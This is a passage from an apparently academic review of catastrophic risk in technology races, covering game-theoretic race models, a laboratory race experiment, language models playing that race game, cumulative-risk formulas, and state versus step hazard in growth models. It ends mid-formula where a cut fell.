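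Counting only the harm to drivers can miss some of the damage. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk. A racer protected from the consequences of a crash has little reason to consider the danger to bystanders. In Stafford and colleagues' model, no racer is protected from the disaster, so risk compensation should be weaker than on a racetrack, but racers still don't take harm to third parties into account.

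Outside competition, people usually offset only part of a safety gain, if any, by taking more risks. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reviews mixed evidence on helmets. In one study it covers, men cycled faster with a helmet but women did not, and in a meta-analysis, helmets reduced injuries with little sign of a downside. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021) found in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* that Americans under mask orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and visited restaurants more. They could not tell whether transmission rose or fell as a result.

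Some of the dispute comes from confusing risk compensation with risk homeostasis, the hypothesis that people have a preferred level of perceived risk and adjust their behavior to restore it. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* separates the two, and its title calls the compensation it found "at best partial". The race models don't require a preferred level of risk. Their racers take more risk when the chance of winning makes it worthwhile, and without a prize they would have no reason to take more risk as attempts become safer.

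In the most direct test so far, a laboratory race by Fernández Domingos and Han, players offset little of the added safety by choosing the unsafe option more often. Each unsafe choice brought a player closer to a prize but raised the risk of losing everything after winning. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum was 10% and 56% in the other two groups. Since a player's risk was the maximum multiplied by the share of unsafe choices, lowering the maximum from 60% to 10% cut the average risk from about 33% to 6%, compared with about 5.6% if behavior had not changed. But a setback hit only the player that caused it, so players had no reason to fear that a rival's recklessness would destroy them both, and the experiment could not produce the chain reaction between leader and laggard that causes most of the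 harm in the model.

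## Leaders, laggards and level races

The cumulative probability of catastrophe includes only future risk, so it can change when a racer learns something, even if no version of the technology has become safer. Stafford and colleagues therefore calculate it separately for the gap state and the tie state.

A laggard that catches up can deploy the less capable version at the lower risk δ₁ instead of δ₀. Its chance of winning also rises to match its rival's, so it has less need to gamble. But a laggard that was waiting may start deploying once it is level. Closing the gap can therefore lower or raise the cumulative probability of catastrophe.

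A technology race may be more dangerous when one competitor is somewhat behind than when the competitors are level, though many people would expect the opposite. Stafford and colleagues compare a technology race to a footrace in which runners can cheat by cutting corners. Level runners won't cheat if they are likely enough to get caught, and runners far behind give up, but those only somewhat behind may see cheating as their one chance.

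### When a gap is more dangerous than a tie

Proposition 2 of *Safety Not Guaranteed* compares the minimum total risk in the two states. The answer depends on enmity e multiplied by 1 − σ₁, which the paper calls low-tech performance. This is the chance that an attempt with the less capable version settles the race instead of failing harmlessly. For some threshold τ, there are three cases:

| e(1 − σ₁) | Before a tie | Once tied | More dangerous state |
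|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2δ₁ | Nobody deploys | Nobody deploys | Neither (both totals are zero) |
| Above 2δ₁, up to τ | Laggard waits | Both deploy partially | Tie |
| Above τ | Laggard deploys | Both deploy partially | Gap |

The threshold τ lies between 2δ₁ and 1 − σ₂ − δ₀ + δ₁. In the lower two rows, the leader's behavior before a tie depends on the other parameters.

The proof requires a low partial implementation risk δ₁, an intermediate full implementation risk δ₀, and learning that is either slow enough or fast enough. If δ₀ were too high, no laggard would gamble, and if it were too low, tied racers would deploy fully instead of partially.

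These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Another proposition covers the case where partial implementation risk is high. Tied racers then don't deploy at all, so the tie is perfectly safe. In numerical calculations over a wide range of other values, a tie is also at least as safe as a gap when enmity and low-tech performance are high enough. This result seems to require that δ₀ is not too far above δ₁ and that the more capable version works reasonably well.

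A tie can be safer even when every racer deploys fully throughout. In the earlier example with a 7% full implementation risk, the total probability of catastrophe was 7.5% starting from a gap and 7.4% starting from a tie. The difference is tiny because the racers are equally reckless in both states, and the tie only makes a safe ending slightly more likely to come before a catastrophe does.

### A laggard that cannot win by waiting

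Take the unreliable, slow-learning technology from the earlier examples, with δ₀ = 11%, δ₁ = 1%, σ₁ = 0.87, σ₂ = 0.75 and α = 0.01. At enmities of 0.5 and 0.95, the leader deploys partially in the gap state, and both racers deploy partially once tied. Only the laggard's choice in the gap differs. Its choice leads to these outcomes, calculated from the model's rules:

| Outcome from the gap state | Laggard waits | Laggard deploys |
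|---|---|---|
| Laggard wins | 2.7% | 8.6% |
| Leader wins | 90.1% | 47.7% |
| Disaster | 7.2% | 43.7% |

A laggard that waits almost always loses, because it has only a 1% chance of learning per round while the leader keeps trying to win. Deploying triples the laggard's chance of victory, but it raises the chance of disaster by much more. The chance of losing falls by 42 percentage points, of which about 36 are added to the chance of disaster and only 6 to the chance of victory.

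The laggard does better by waiting unless losing is nearly as bad for it as a disaster. At an enmity of 0.95, it deploys, because deploying is worth −0.89 to it and waiting is worth −0.93. Waiting becomes the better choice when enmity is 0.5, at −0.52 compared with −0.68 for deploying.

Leaving learning aside, the laggard can compare one attempt of its own with one by the leader, counting a disaster as a loss of 1 and the leader's winning as a loss of e. Either attempt has an 87% chance of failing harmlessly. The laggard's own attempt has an 11% chance of causing a disaster and otherwise either fails harmlessly or wins, so its expected loss is 0.11. The leader's attempt has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a 12% chance of winning, so the laggard's expected loss is 0.01 + 0.12e. The laggard therefore prefers its own attempt when e exceeds 0.1/0.12, or about 0.83. Learning raises this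 threshold to about 0.86, because waiting leaves more rounds between attempts in which the laggard might catch up.

| Enmity | Total from the gap | Total from the tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.21% | 7.24% |
| 0.95 | 43.7% | 7.24% |

At 0.5, the tie and the gap are almost equally dangerous, even though two racers deploy in the tie and only one in the gap. The tie has more attempts per round, but each attempt is equally dangerous and equally likely to settle the race in both states. If nobody ever learned, the cumulative probability of catastrophe would be exactly δ₁/(1 − σ₁), or 7.7%, in both. The tie is slightly riskier only because there are fewer rounds between attempts, and so fewer chances to master the technology.

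At 0.95, catching up cuts the remaining risk from 43.7% to 7.2%. But it happens in only about 3% of these races, so the possibility of a tie barely lowers the total risk measured from the gap.

The jump near 0.86 is artificial, like those in the previous section. Knowledge comes in whole levels, so racers in the model are either tied or at least one level apart. Stafford and colleagues expect that racers would grow more cautious as the gap narrowed, even before they were level.

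Despite this result, the paper cautions that a third country's best policy may be neither to help the laggard catch up nor to help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Partial help could backfire, because a laggard too weak to try may become strong enough to gamble. In the example, lowering enmity from 0.95 to 0.5 reduces the total probability of catastrophe starting from the gap by as much as closing the gap would, and lowering it to 0.15 removes the risk in both states. Lowering enmity also avoids having to judge how capable the laggard is.

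### Three racers

Proposition 2, like Proposition 1, still holds with more than two racers. With three, the gap itself can take different forms, and Stafford and colleagues report which state is safest:

- When enmity or low-tech performance is fairly low, the safest state has one leader and two laggards.
- When both are high, it is a three-way tie.
- In between, a race with two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either.

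The pattern is the same as with two racers. Laggards are harmless while they wait, so having more of them can be good, but they become the main source of danger once they start to gamble.

A third racer also weakens the case for waiting together. If all the tied racers wait, each has a one in two chance of winning when there are two of them, but only one in three when there are three. At the values above, two tied racers can wait for mastery if enmity is at most about 0.15, but three can do so only if it is at most about 0.12. Stafford and colleagues therefore suspect that greater openness would be riskier with more competitors. Theft of secrets might let a dangerous laggard catch up with the leader, but it could also enable several new racers to deploy.

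### A race in the laboratory

The laboratory race by Fernández Domingos and Han also shows how people respond to a rival and to their own position. They recruited participants online in 2024 and 2025 and paired them to play companies competing for technological supremacy. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points than Safe in that round, whatever the other player chose. The race ended at a random point after at least five rounds. The player who was ahead then won 100 points, or both got 50 if they were level.

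A winner could then lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of Unsafe choices. Each player could see the other's past moves, progress and accumulated risk.

Of 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

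The researchers preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. They expected more caution at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but participants chose Unsafe almost equally often in both groups. They also expected that participants' willingness to take risks would predict Unsafe choices. They measured this willingness before the race by asking each participant to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain payment to a very uncertain one, but the choice of gamble did not predict how participants raced.

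Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the same data. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent's last move was Unsafe. In their fullest regression, an Unsafe move by the opponent had a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002), which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 for players who had chosen Safe themselves and were about level. Such a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time.

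The evidence that falling behind makes players choose Unsafe is weaker, although this finding gives the paper its title. Each step of lead had a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048), so a player one step behind had about 1.3 times the odds of choosing Unsafe as a level player. But this holds only after a round in which both players chose Safe. After a player's own Unsafe move, the regression's interaction terms make the coefficient positive, so leaders were if anything more likely than laggards to choose Unsafe again. The negative coefficient also loses statistical significance when the regression omits the player's first move, and the coefficient is positive in a simpler regression without interactions.

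Even the opponent effect depends somewhat on the method. The coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in a regression that allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. Some pairs may have settled into Unsafe play together, which would make each player's moves predict the other's without directly causing them. Fernández Domingos and Han describe the coefficients as associations, not causal effects.

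Comparisons between the risk groups also need care. The team added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and the groups played at different times. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. The regressions adjust for nationality, but the groups may differ in other ways.

### What theory predicts for this game

With an average race of nine rounds, and r as the maximum risk, the expected earnings of players who never change their choice are:

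| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Player always Unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − r) | 68 × (1 − r) |

If both players always play Safe, neither gains by switching when r is at least 1 − 59/121.6, or 0.515. If both always play Unsafe, neither gains by switching when r is at most 1 − 5.4/68, or 0.921. Between these thresholds, both pairs of strategies are equilibria. The 60% and 90% groups are both in this range, so this simple version of the game gives no firm reason to expect them to behave differently.

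The thresholds apply only if players must choose one action for the whole race. Fernández Domingos and Han also consider players who start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy their opponent's last move. Always playing Safe is then not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a rival can open with one Unsafe move, play Safe afterwards, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race, that rival's setback risk is only 10%, even when the maximum is 90%.

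In the equilibria of this larger game, players always choose Unsafe when the maximum risk is 10% or 60%. At 90%, the only equilibrium has both players start with Safe and copy each other, so nobody ever plays Unsafe. Among real participants, Unsafe play did not collapse in this way between 60% and 90%. The researchers' evolutionary model comes closer to the human results only when its players imitate success weakly and experiment often.

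### Why a longer race is not more dangerous here

The experiment has a random end time, but a longer race does not by itself increase the risk. A player who always chooses Unsafe in the 60% group has a 60% chance of a setback after winning, whether the race lasts five rounds or fifty. If each Unsafe choice carried its own independent risk, the total risk would grow with every such choice. The last column below uses a risk of 9.7% per Unsafe choice, which reaches the experiment's 60% after nine rounds.

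| Rounds, all Unsafe | Risk in the experiment | Risk if each choice adds danger |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 40% |
| 9 | 60% | 60% |
| 20 | 60% | 87% |

A longer race can make an early Unsafe choice less risky. If the player chooses Safe in every other round, one Unsafe choice carries a 12% risk in a five-round race but only 3% in a twenty-round race. In a race with repeated deployment attempts, however, choosing Safe later does not reduce the risk from an earlier Unsafe choice.

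Only winners risk a setback, which creates a further problem for the finding about laggards. A player who finishes behind keeps all their points, however often they chose Unsafe. Someone who expects to lose can therefore earn an extra 1.4 points per round by playing Unsafe, at no risk. That would produce more Unsafe play among laggards even if none of them hoped to catch up.

The experiment supports the view that people respond to a rival's recklessness. But because a player's setback never hurts the rival, the experiment cannot test whether a desperate laggard would accept a high risk of shared disaster.

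### The evolutionary model behind the experiment

The experiment adapts a model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In that model, a race has a fixed number of development steps, W, and no random end. Safe developers need W rounds to finish, while unsafe developers work s times as fast and need only W/s. Everybody earns small benefits along the way, and the first to finish wins a large prize.

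The model represents the risk of disaster as a multiplier on earnings. A developer that always ignores safety loses everything with probability p and so keeps 1 − p of its earnings on average. One that ignores safety half the time loses everything with probability p/2. The experiment used the same rule, except that only winners could lose their earnings.

The model follows a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than calculating an equilibrium. Some always play Safe, some always play Unsafe, and some start with Safe and then copy their rival.

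If the race is short and the prize dwarfs everything else, two comparisons determine the outcome:

1. Two safe developers share a prize B, for B/2 each. Two unsafe ones share it s times as fast but keep only 1 − p of it. Measured per development step, safety pays better for the pair when p is above 1 − 1/s.
2. For safety to spread by imitation, it must do better on average when a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. A safe developer gets half a prize from the first and nothing from the second. An unsafe developer gets a whole prize and half a prize, both s times as fast and reduced by the risk. Safety wins this comparison only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

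At s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, all developers would earn more if everyone were safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone, and in a short race they recommend regulating unsafe development only there. Below 33%, they conclude that ignoring safety makes everyone better off, but their model counts only developers' earnings, not harm to outsiders.

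More competitors widen the dilemma zone. With five developers, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because even one unsafe developer will probably win the prize.

The supplement also models disasters in which safe rivals lose some or all of their own earnings. In a short race, this doesn't change the thresholds, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has little else to lose. In a long race, where regular earnings matter more, sharing the harm makes unsafe development more common because safety protects developers less.

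No outcome in this model is worse than earning nothing. In Stafford and colleagues' model, by contrast, every racer prefers defeat to disaster, which makes a laggard wait when enmity is moderate.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the experiment with language models as players. They first reran the regression on the published human data and got almost the same coefficients, 0.606 for the opponent's last move and −0.295 for a lead. This confirms the original calculation but adds no evidence about people.

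Seven language models then played two-player races against copies of themselves. Their rates of Unsafe play over the first five rounds varied far more than the differences between the human risk groups:

| Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano almost matches the human average, but its moves depend on different facts about the race. Pham and colleagues measured how much each fact helped a statistical model predict a player's next move. For humans, the opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight and the progress gap for 14%. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 7% and 33%. Only Claude Sonnet 5 was close to the human pattern, with 51% on the opponent's last move. The human data again point more clearly to copying the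 rival than to fear of falling behind.

Before interpreting any choices, the team also checked whether a language model could follow the game. They gave 685 test questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall the rules | 97.4% |
| Work out who won and what they earned | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
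| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

A model can therefore repeat the rules and still fail to identify who is ahead. An apparent response to falling behind might then be unrelated to the player's real position. Much larger models probably track the race better, but the audit did not test the seven models whose choices the study compares.

The presentation of the game also affected players' choices. When the researchers showed players the immediate payoff, progress and risk of each option, the share of Unsafe choices rose from 52.0% to 60.8%, although the rules were the same.

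Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using two of the OpenAI models. Without any instruction about its attitude to risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when in last place. The pattern reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as strongly inclined to take risks, with leaders choosing Unsafe 63% of the time and trailers 50%.

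The reversal probably comes from how players reach the lead. Unsafe moves are faster, so a player who favors them tends to end up in front. The same selection effect could hide a fear of falling behind in the human data, where winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. To separate this fear from the selection effect, an experiment would have to assign positions at random, for example by giving one player a head start.

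## Risks that change or depend on one another across attempts

The formula 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ assumes that each deployment attempt independently carries the same probability of catastrophe, d, but real attempts may not. Racers can learn from earlier attempts or be unsure of the odds to begin with, and both lower the total risk below what the formula gives. Danger may also build up with time, between attempts as well as during them, which raises the total. Or the danger may lie at one hidden level of the technology, so that only the first attempt to reach it is risky, which can raise or lower the total.

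### When each attempt is safer than the last

Suppose the first attempt carries a 10% risk and each later attempt carries half the risk of the one before. The chance that every attempt passes safely is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, which approaches about 0.813. An endless series of attempts therefore has a cumulative catastrophe probability of about 18.7%, whereas a constant 10% risk would make catastrophe certain. The first five attempts account for 18.2 percentage points of the total.

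In general, if no single attempt is certain to cause a disaster, the total probability of disaster over endless attempts stays below 100% exactly when the individual risks add up to a finite number. Here they add up to 0.2.

Disaster can be certain in the long run even if the risk per attempt falls towards zero. If the nth attempt carries a risk of 10%/n, the risks add up to infinity, so disaster is certain if attempts continue forever. The cumulative probability can rise very slowly, however. In this example it is 26% after ten attempts, 53% after a thousand and 76% after a million.

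In *The Probability of Nuclear War*, Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) studied the same question with years in place of attempts. They assumed a starting probability of war and a factor that reduces it each year. If the risk falls by the same proportion every year, the eventual probability of war is below 1, whatever the starting probability. It goes to 1 if the risk never falls, or if the reductions themselves shrink at a constant rate. For example, suppose a 10% yearly risk falls by a half after the first year, by a quarter after the second, by an eighth after the third, and so on. The yearly risk levels off at about 2.9%, so the probability of war still goes to 1.

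Avenhaus and colleagues stress the reduction factor in particular. The totals for endless attempts bear them out:

| Fall in risk from one attempt to the next | First attempt 10% | First attempt 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 64% | 40% |
| 25% | 34% | 18% |
| 50% | 19% | 10% |

If the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth with each attempt, halving the starting risk lowers the total risk from 64% to 40%. If the risk still starts at 10% but falls by a quarter with each attempt, the total is 34%.

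In a race, the cumulative risk also depends on whether racers learn from each other's attempts. If two racers learn only from their own attempts, and each starts with a 10% risk that halves after every attempt, their combined cumulative risk is 34% instead of 19%. The risk per attempt may not fall at all if racers respond to each lesson by deploying something more capable, as in the risk compensation described earlier.

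### When nobody knows the odds

Now suppose a technology is equally likely to be completely harmless or to carry a 20% risk per attempt. The average risk is 10% per attempt, for which the formula gives a 65% total over ten attempts. The true total is about 45%, because the chance of catastrophe over ten attempts is 89% if the technology is dangerous and zero if it is harmless. The total cannot exceed 50%, however many attempts are made, because there is a 50% chance that the technology is harmless.

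The formula is wrong here because all the attempts depend on the same unknown fact, whether the design they share is harmless. Its answer of 65% would be correct if each attempt used a new design with its own 50% chance of being harmless.

Each safe attempt is also evidence for the harmless case. After k safe attempts, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the technology is dangerous at 0.8ᵏ/(1 + 0.8ᵏ):

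| Safe attempts so far | Probability that it is dangerous | Risk of the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 44% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 25% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.9% |

The technology stays the same throughout, although the last column looks like a record of engineers making it safer. Someone who sees only a run of safe attempts can't tell whether engineers improved the technology or it never changed. The difference matters if the technology is redesigned, because the old record could then be worthless as evidence, while engineers who had learned something might be able to apply it to the new design.

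The same reasoning can rule out high estimates. A constant 7% yearly risk of nuclear war would have made at least one war 99% likely in the 70 years after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. No such war happened, so the yearly risk was probably far lower for most of that time.

Uncertainty about the risk per round also lowers the total probability of disaster in a race that somebody may win. If each round has a 10% chance of a safe victory (w), and the risk of disaster per round (d) is equally likely to be 0 or 20%, the ratio rule d/(d + w) gives totals of 0 and 67%, which average 33%. If the risk were known to be 10%, the average of 0 and 20%, the total would be 50%.

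All of these comparisons hold the average risk fixed. A forecaster who uses the most likely risk instead can make a much worse mistake in the opposite direction. Suppose experts are 90% sure that the risk per attempt is 0.1%, but think there is a 10% chance that it is 20%. Over ten attempts, the most likely value gives a total of 1%. The true total is 9.8%, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. (The average risk, about 2.1%, gives 19%, which is too high by a factor of two.)

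### When the danger lies beyond a hidden threshold

People once worried that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, but this risk doesn't recur with each explosion as it would with each roll of a die. If one 20-kiloton explosion fails to ignite the air, another like it will fail too, because the physics is the same. Only a bomb bigger than any before it tests something new. The risk of a mistaken launch does recur, since a warning system that worked yesterday may still fail today.

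To model this kind of danger, give each version of the technology a level, and suppose that disaster strikes as soon as anybody passes an unknown threshold. If M is the highest level that anybody reaches, then

P = Pr(threshold is at or below M).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this expression, and neither does the number of racers. They matter only if they push M higher.

For example, if the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, one attempt at level 2 carries a 20% risk. Ten attempts at level 2 also carry a total risk of 20%, whereas the simple formula would give 89%.

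The formula underestimates the total risk when each attempt goes further than the last. Suppose racers climb from level 0 to level 5 in five equal steps, and the first step carries a 10% risk. If nothing goes wrong, the threshold for catastrophe must lie in the remaining nine of the ten levels, so the second step carries a risk of one in nine, or 11.1%. The later steps carry risks of 12.5%, 14.3% and 16.7%, and the total risk is 50%. Applying the initial 10% to all five steps would give only 41%. A single leap to level 5 also carries a 50% risk, so small steps don't make the climb safer unless the racers notice warning signs on the way and stop.

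In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, only the leader's technology affects the risk of catastrophe, so a rival that is nearly as advanced adds no danger of its own. Their starkest example is an AI that could rapidly improve itself and cause human extinction once it passes some unknown level.

When every racer can independently cause the disaster, as in an earlier example, a careless laggard can account for most of the risk. If all racers share the same threshold for disaster, the laggard adds no risk until it overtakes the leader. Real rivals probably fall between these cases, because two systems with the same capability can have different flaws. A leader's safe attempt is then some evidence that a rival's version is safe, but doesn't guarantee it.

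### When danger builds up with time

The simple formula used so far leaves out the risk of catastrophe between attempts. Suppose that ten attempts carry a 1% risk each, and that having the technology around adds a risk of 2% a year. The attempts alone give a total risk of 9.6%. The yearly risk raises the total to 11% if the racers make the ten attempts over ten months, and to 26% if they take ten years.

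Economists divide the danger into state hazard, the risk from each unit of time spent at a given technology level, and step hazard, the risk from each advance to a new level. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and compares it to a mountain climb, where each day spent high up is dangerous and so is each stretch climbed.

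In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) call the two kinds of danger state risk and transition risk. They use the distinction to ask whether faster technological progress makes an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare) more likely.

Their central step is a change of variables. Let A be the technology level, h(A) the state hazard per year at that level, and v(A) the speed of progress in levels per year. The cumulative hazard H is the state hazard added up over time:

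H = ∫ h(A) dt.

If technology never moves backwards, it crosses each level once, and crossing a small interval dA takes dA/v(A) years. So

H = ∫ [h(A)/v(A)] dA.

Doubling the speed halves the time spent at every level and so halves the cumulative hazard. The yearly hazard may well rise in the short run, because society reaches the dangerous levels sooner, but it also leaves them sooner.

Step hazard works differently. If each new level carries a hazard k(A), the hazard per year is k(A)v(A), and the speed cancels out:

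H = ∫ k(A)v(A) × [1/v(A)] dA = ∫ k(A) dA.

This is the continuous version of the earlier result that making attempts half as often leaves the total unchanged.

The cancellation depends on each advance being equally dangerous at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner relax this by letting the yearly step hazard be proportional to v^ζ, so that the cumulative hazard becomes ∫ k(A)v(A)^(ζ−1) dA. Going faster lowers this total if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1, where the yearly hazard is convex in the rate of experimentation. Their conference slides (2025) describe the case above 1 as one where experiments are riskier when run at the same time than when run one after another.

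The following table applies this to a technology that must pass ten levels. The state hazard is 1% a year, and the step hazard is 1% per level at a speed of one level a year.

| Levels per year | State hazard only | Step hazard only, ζ = 1 | Step hazard only, ζ = 2 | State hazard plus step hazard with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 9.5% | 4.9% | 22% |
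| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 9.5% | 18% | 22% |

In the last column, the safest speed is one level a year. Going slower increases state hazard by more than it reduces step hazard, and going faster increases step hazard by more than it reduces state hazard.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) put this trade-off at the centre of the December 2025 version of their paper. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's essay on the paper, quotes a passage in which they grant that convexity can limit the safest speed, although that speed stays above zero whenever some state risk exists. 2PM then argues that speed is the only way to reduce exposure, which goes well beyond the paper. In the 2024 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their results are no argument against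 regulating risky technologies, and that speeding up vaccines while discouraging work that makes pathogens easier to engineer may reduce risk more than speeding up everything.

### Why the danger would ever end

The argument for speed assumes that the hazard eventually falls far enough to keep the cumulative hazard finite. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration only makes it happen sooner.

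Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect safety because people who get richer will spend more on it. In their 2024 model, a planner can give up some consumption to lower the hazard. At first, consumption is too valuable to sacrifice, and the hazard rises with technology. Later, an extra unit of consumption matters less and there is more to lose, so the planner spends heavily on safety and the hazard falls. They call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

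Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on a parameter γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption declines as people get richer. If γ is above 1, the hazard falls exponentially and long-run survival is possible. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, like the 10%/n risk above, so catastrophe is still certain.

Their simulation, with a γ of 1.5, 2% annual growth and a present hazard of 0.1% a year, gives a 65% chance of long-run survival. A sudden ten-year leap forward in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, so the gain from speed can be small even where the theory favours it.

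The planner's response can also change the result for step hazard. Once the planner starts sacrificing consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β measures how strongly the hazard responds to those sacrifices. With a β of 2 and a γ of 1.5, the limit on ζ is 5 instead of 1. Faster progress makes each moment more dangerous, so the planner takes more precautions. But this assumes that one precaution can cover many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works like that, whereas safety equipment has to be bought for every laboratory, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out.

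For a technology race, the bigger problem is the lack of a single planner. A racer that slows down for safety falls behind its rivals, however rich it is. A reader raised this concern in the online discussion of an earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019), warning that competition between nation-states could change things substantially.

### Is standing still so dangerous?

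In the state-hazard model, permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain, because any constant hazard adds up to infinity if it lasts for ever.

Another reader in the 2019 discussion doubted that the hazard would stay constant. If growth stopped, nobody would be inventing dangerous technologies, so the hazard might drop close to zero. The reader started with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a risk of about 19% from human causes over the next century. Removing the risk from AI and unforeseen technologies, and some of the risk from engineered pandemics, left between 0.3% and 4%.

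Trammell replied that Ord's figure mostly reflects technologies expected later in the century. If the current hazard is, say, 1% a century, most of it probably comes from existing dangers such as nuclear stockpiles. Stopping growth would then lower the hazard from 1% to perhaps 0.8%, rather than from 20% to 1%.

Trammell is probably right that the hazard would not vanish under stagnation, but his numbers make stagnation look rather safe for a long time. At 0.8% a century, the cumulative risk takes about 8,600 years to reach 50%. If continued progress meant a 20% risk followed by perfect safety, stagnation would have the lower cumulative risk for the first 2,800 years. A reader of *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* makes the related point that speeding through the dangerous period looks less attractive if the present risk is low and the peak ahead is high. The case for speed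 therefore depends heavily on how much weight one gives the very distant future. It also barely applies to a pause of a few years, which adds only a few years of today's state hazard.

### When safety needs calendar time

A pause adds exposure, but it may also make later technology levels safer if safety research takes time and cannot speed up along with everything else. The change of variables leaves out this effect because it assumes that the hazard depends only on the technology level, regardless of when a society reaches it.

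Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give an example in which the hazard at time t is A × (1 + t)⁻², where A is the level of technology and the second factor represents safety measures that improve with calendar time. If technology grows as (1 + t)ᵏ, the cumulative hazard is 1/(1 − k) for k below 1 and infinite otherwise. Faster growth therefore raises the probability of catastrophe, from 63% with no growth (k = 0) to 86% at k = 0.5, and makes catastrophe certain at k = 1 or above.

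In the 2019 discussion, one reader cited Wei Dai's argument that safe advanced AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and receives less effort, so slower growth would give safety work time to catch up. Another replied that the resources spent on safety matter more than the time available, and that a poor and reckless society might waste the extra years. Both could be right, since money and time can only partly replace each other in most research.

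*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) combines these effects by multiplying both kinds of hazard by e^(−S), where S is the stock of safety knowledge. During a pause, the step hazard stops, while the state hazard continues but falls as safety knowledge grows.

Whether a pause lowers the total then depends on when it happens. Suppose the path ahead carries a cumulative hazard of 1, or a 63% probability of catastrophe, and each extra year of safety research halves all later hazard. A one-year pause at a level with a state hazard of 0.2% a month adds 0.017 to the cumulative hazard and halves the hazard after the pause to 0.5, so the probability falls to 40%. The same pause at a level with a state hazard of 10% a month adds 0.87, and the probability rises to 74%. A short pause helps only if the current state hazard is below the rate of learning times the hazard still ahead, a threshold of about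 5.8% a month in this example. Racers who pause only once the technology is obviously dangerous may therefore pause too late to reduce the risk.

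## Races that end only when the racers choose to stop

Some technology races have no finish line because no single deployment secures a permanent lead. A firm with a better AI model earns more than its rivals this year, but one of them may overtake it next year. If developing the technology is dangerous, such a race ends only when a disaster occurs or everyone stops. The racers therefore partly choose the end time, and the cumulative probability of catastrophe depends on when they would choose to stop.

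### How far two firms will go

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms. Each advances its technology at a steady rate, say one level a year, until it stops for good. A firm's profits rise with its own level and fall with its rival's. A disaster permanently wipes out both firms' profits. The hazard rate of a disaster depends only on the frontier, the level of the more advanced firm, and falls to zero once both firms have stopped.

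A firm deciding whether to continue compares two rates. One is the gain from development, the percentage by which another year of development raises all its later profits. The other is the hazard rate, the rate at which it risks losing all those profits by continuing. If its rival's technology stayed where it was, the firm should stop as soon as the hazard rate reached the gain.

This rule gives two bounds on the final frontier. The lower bound is where a firm stops if its rival never got past level zero. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm a monopolist. The upper bound is where a firm stops if it is tied with its rival and keeps assuming, wrongly, that the rival will get no further.

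For example, suppose the two firms split a market of fixed size. A firm at level a with a rival at level b gets the share

e^(0.2a) / (e^(0.2a) + e^(0.2b)),

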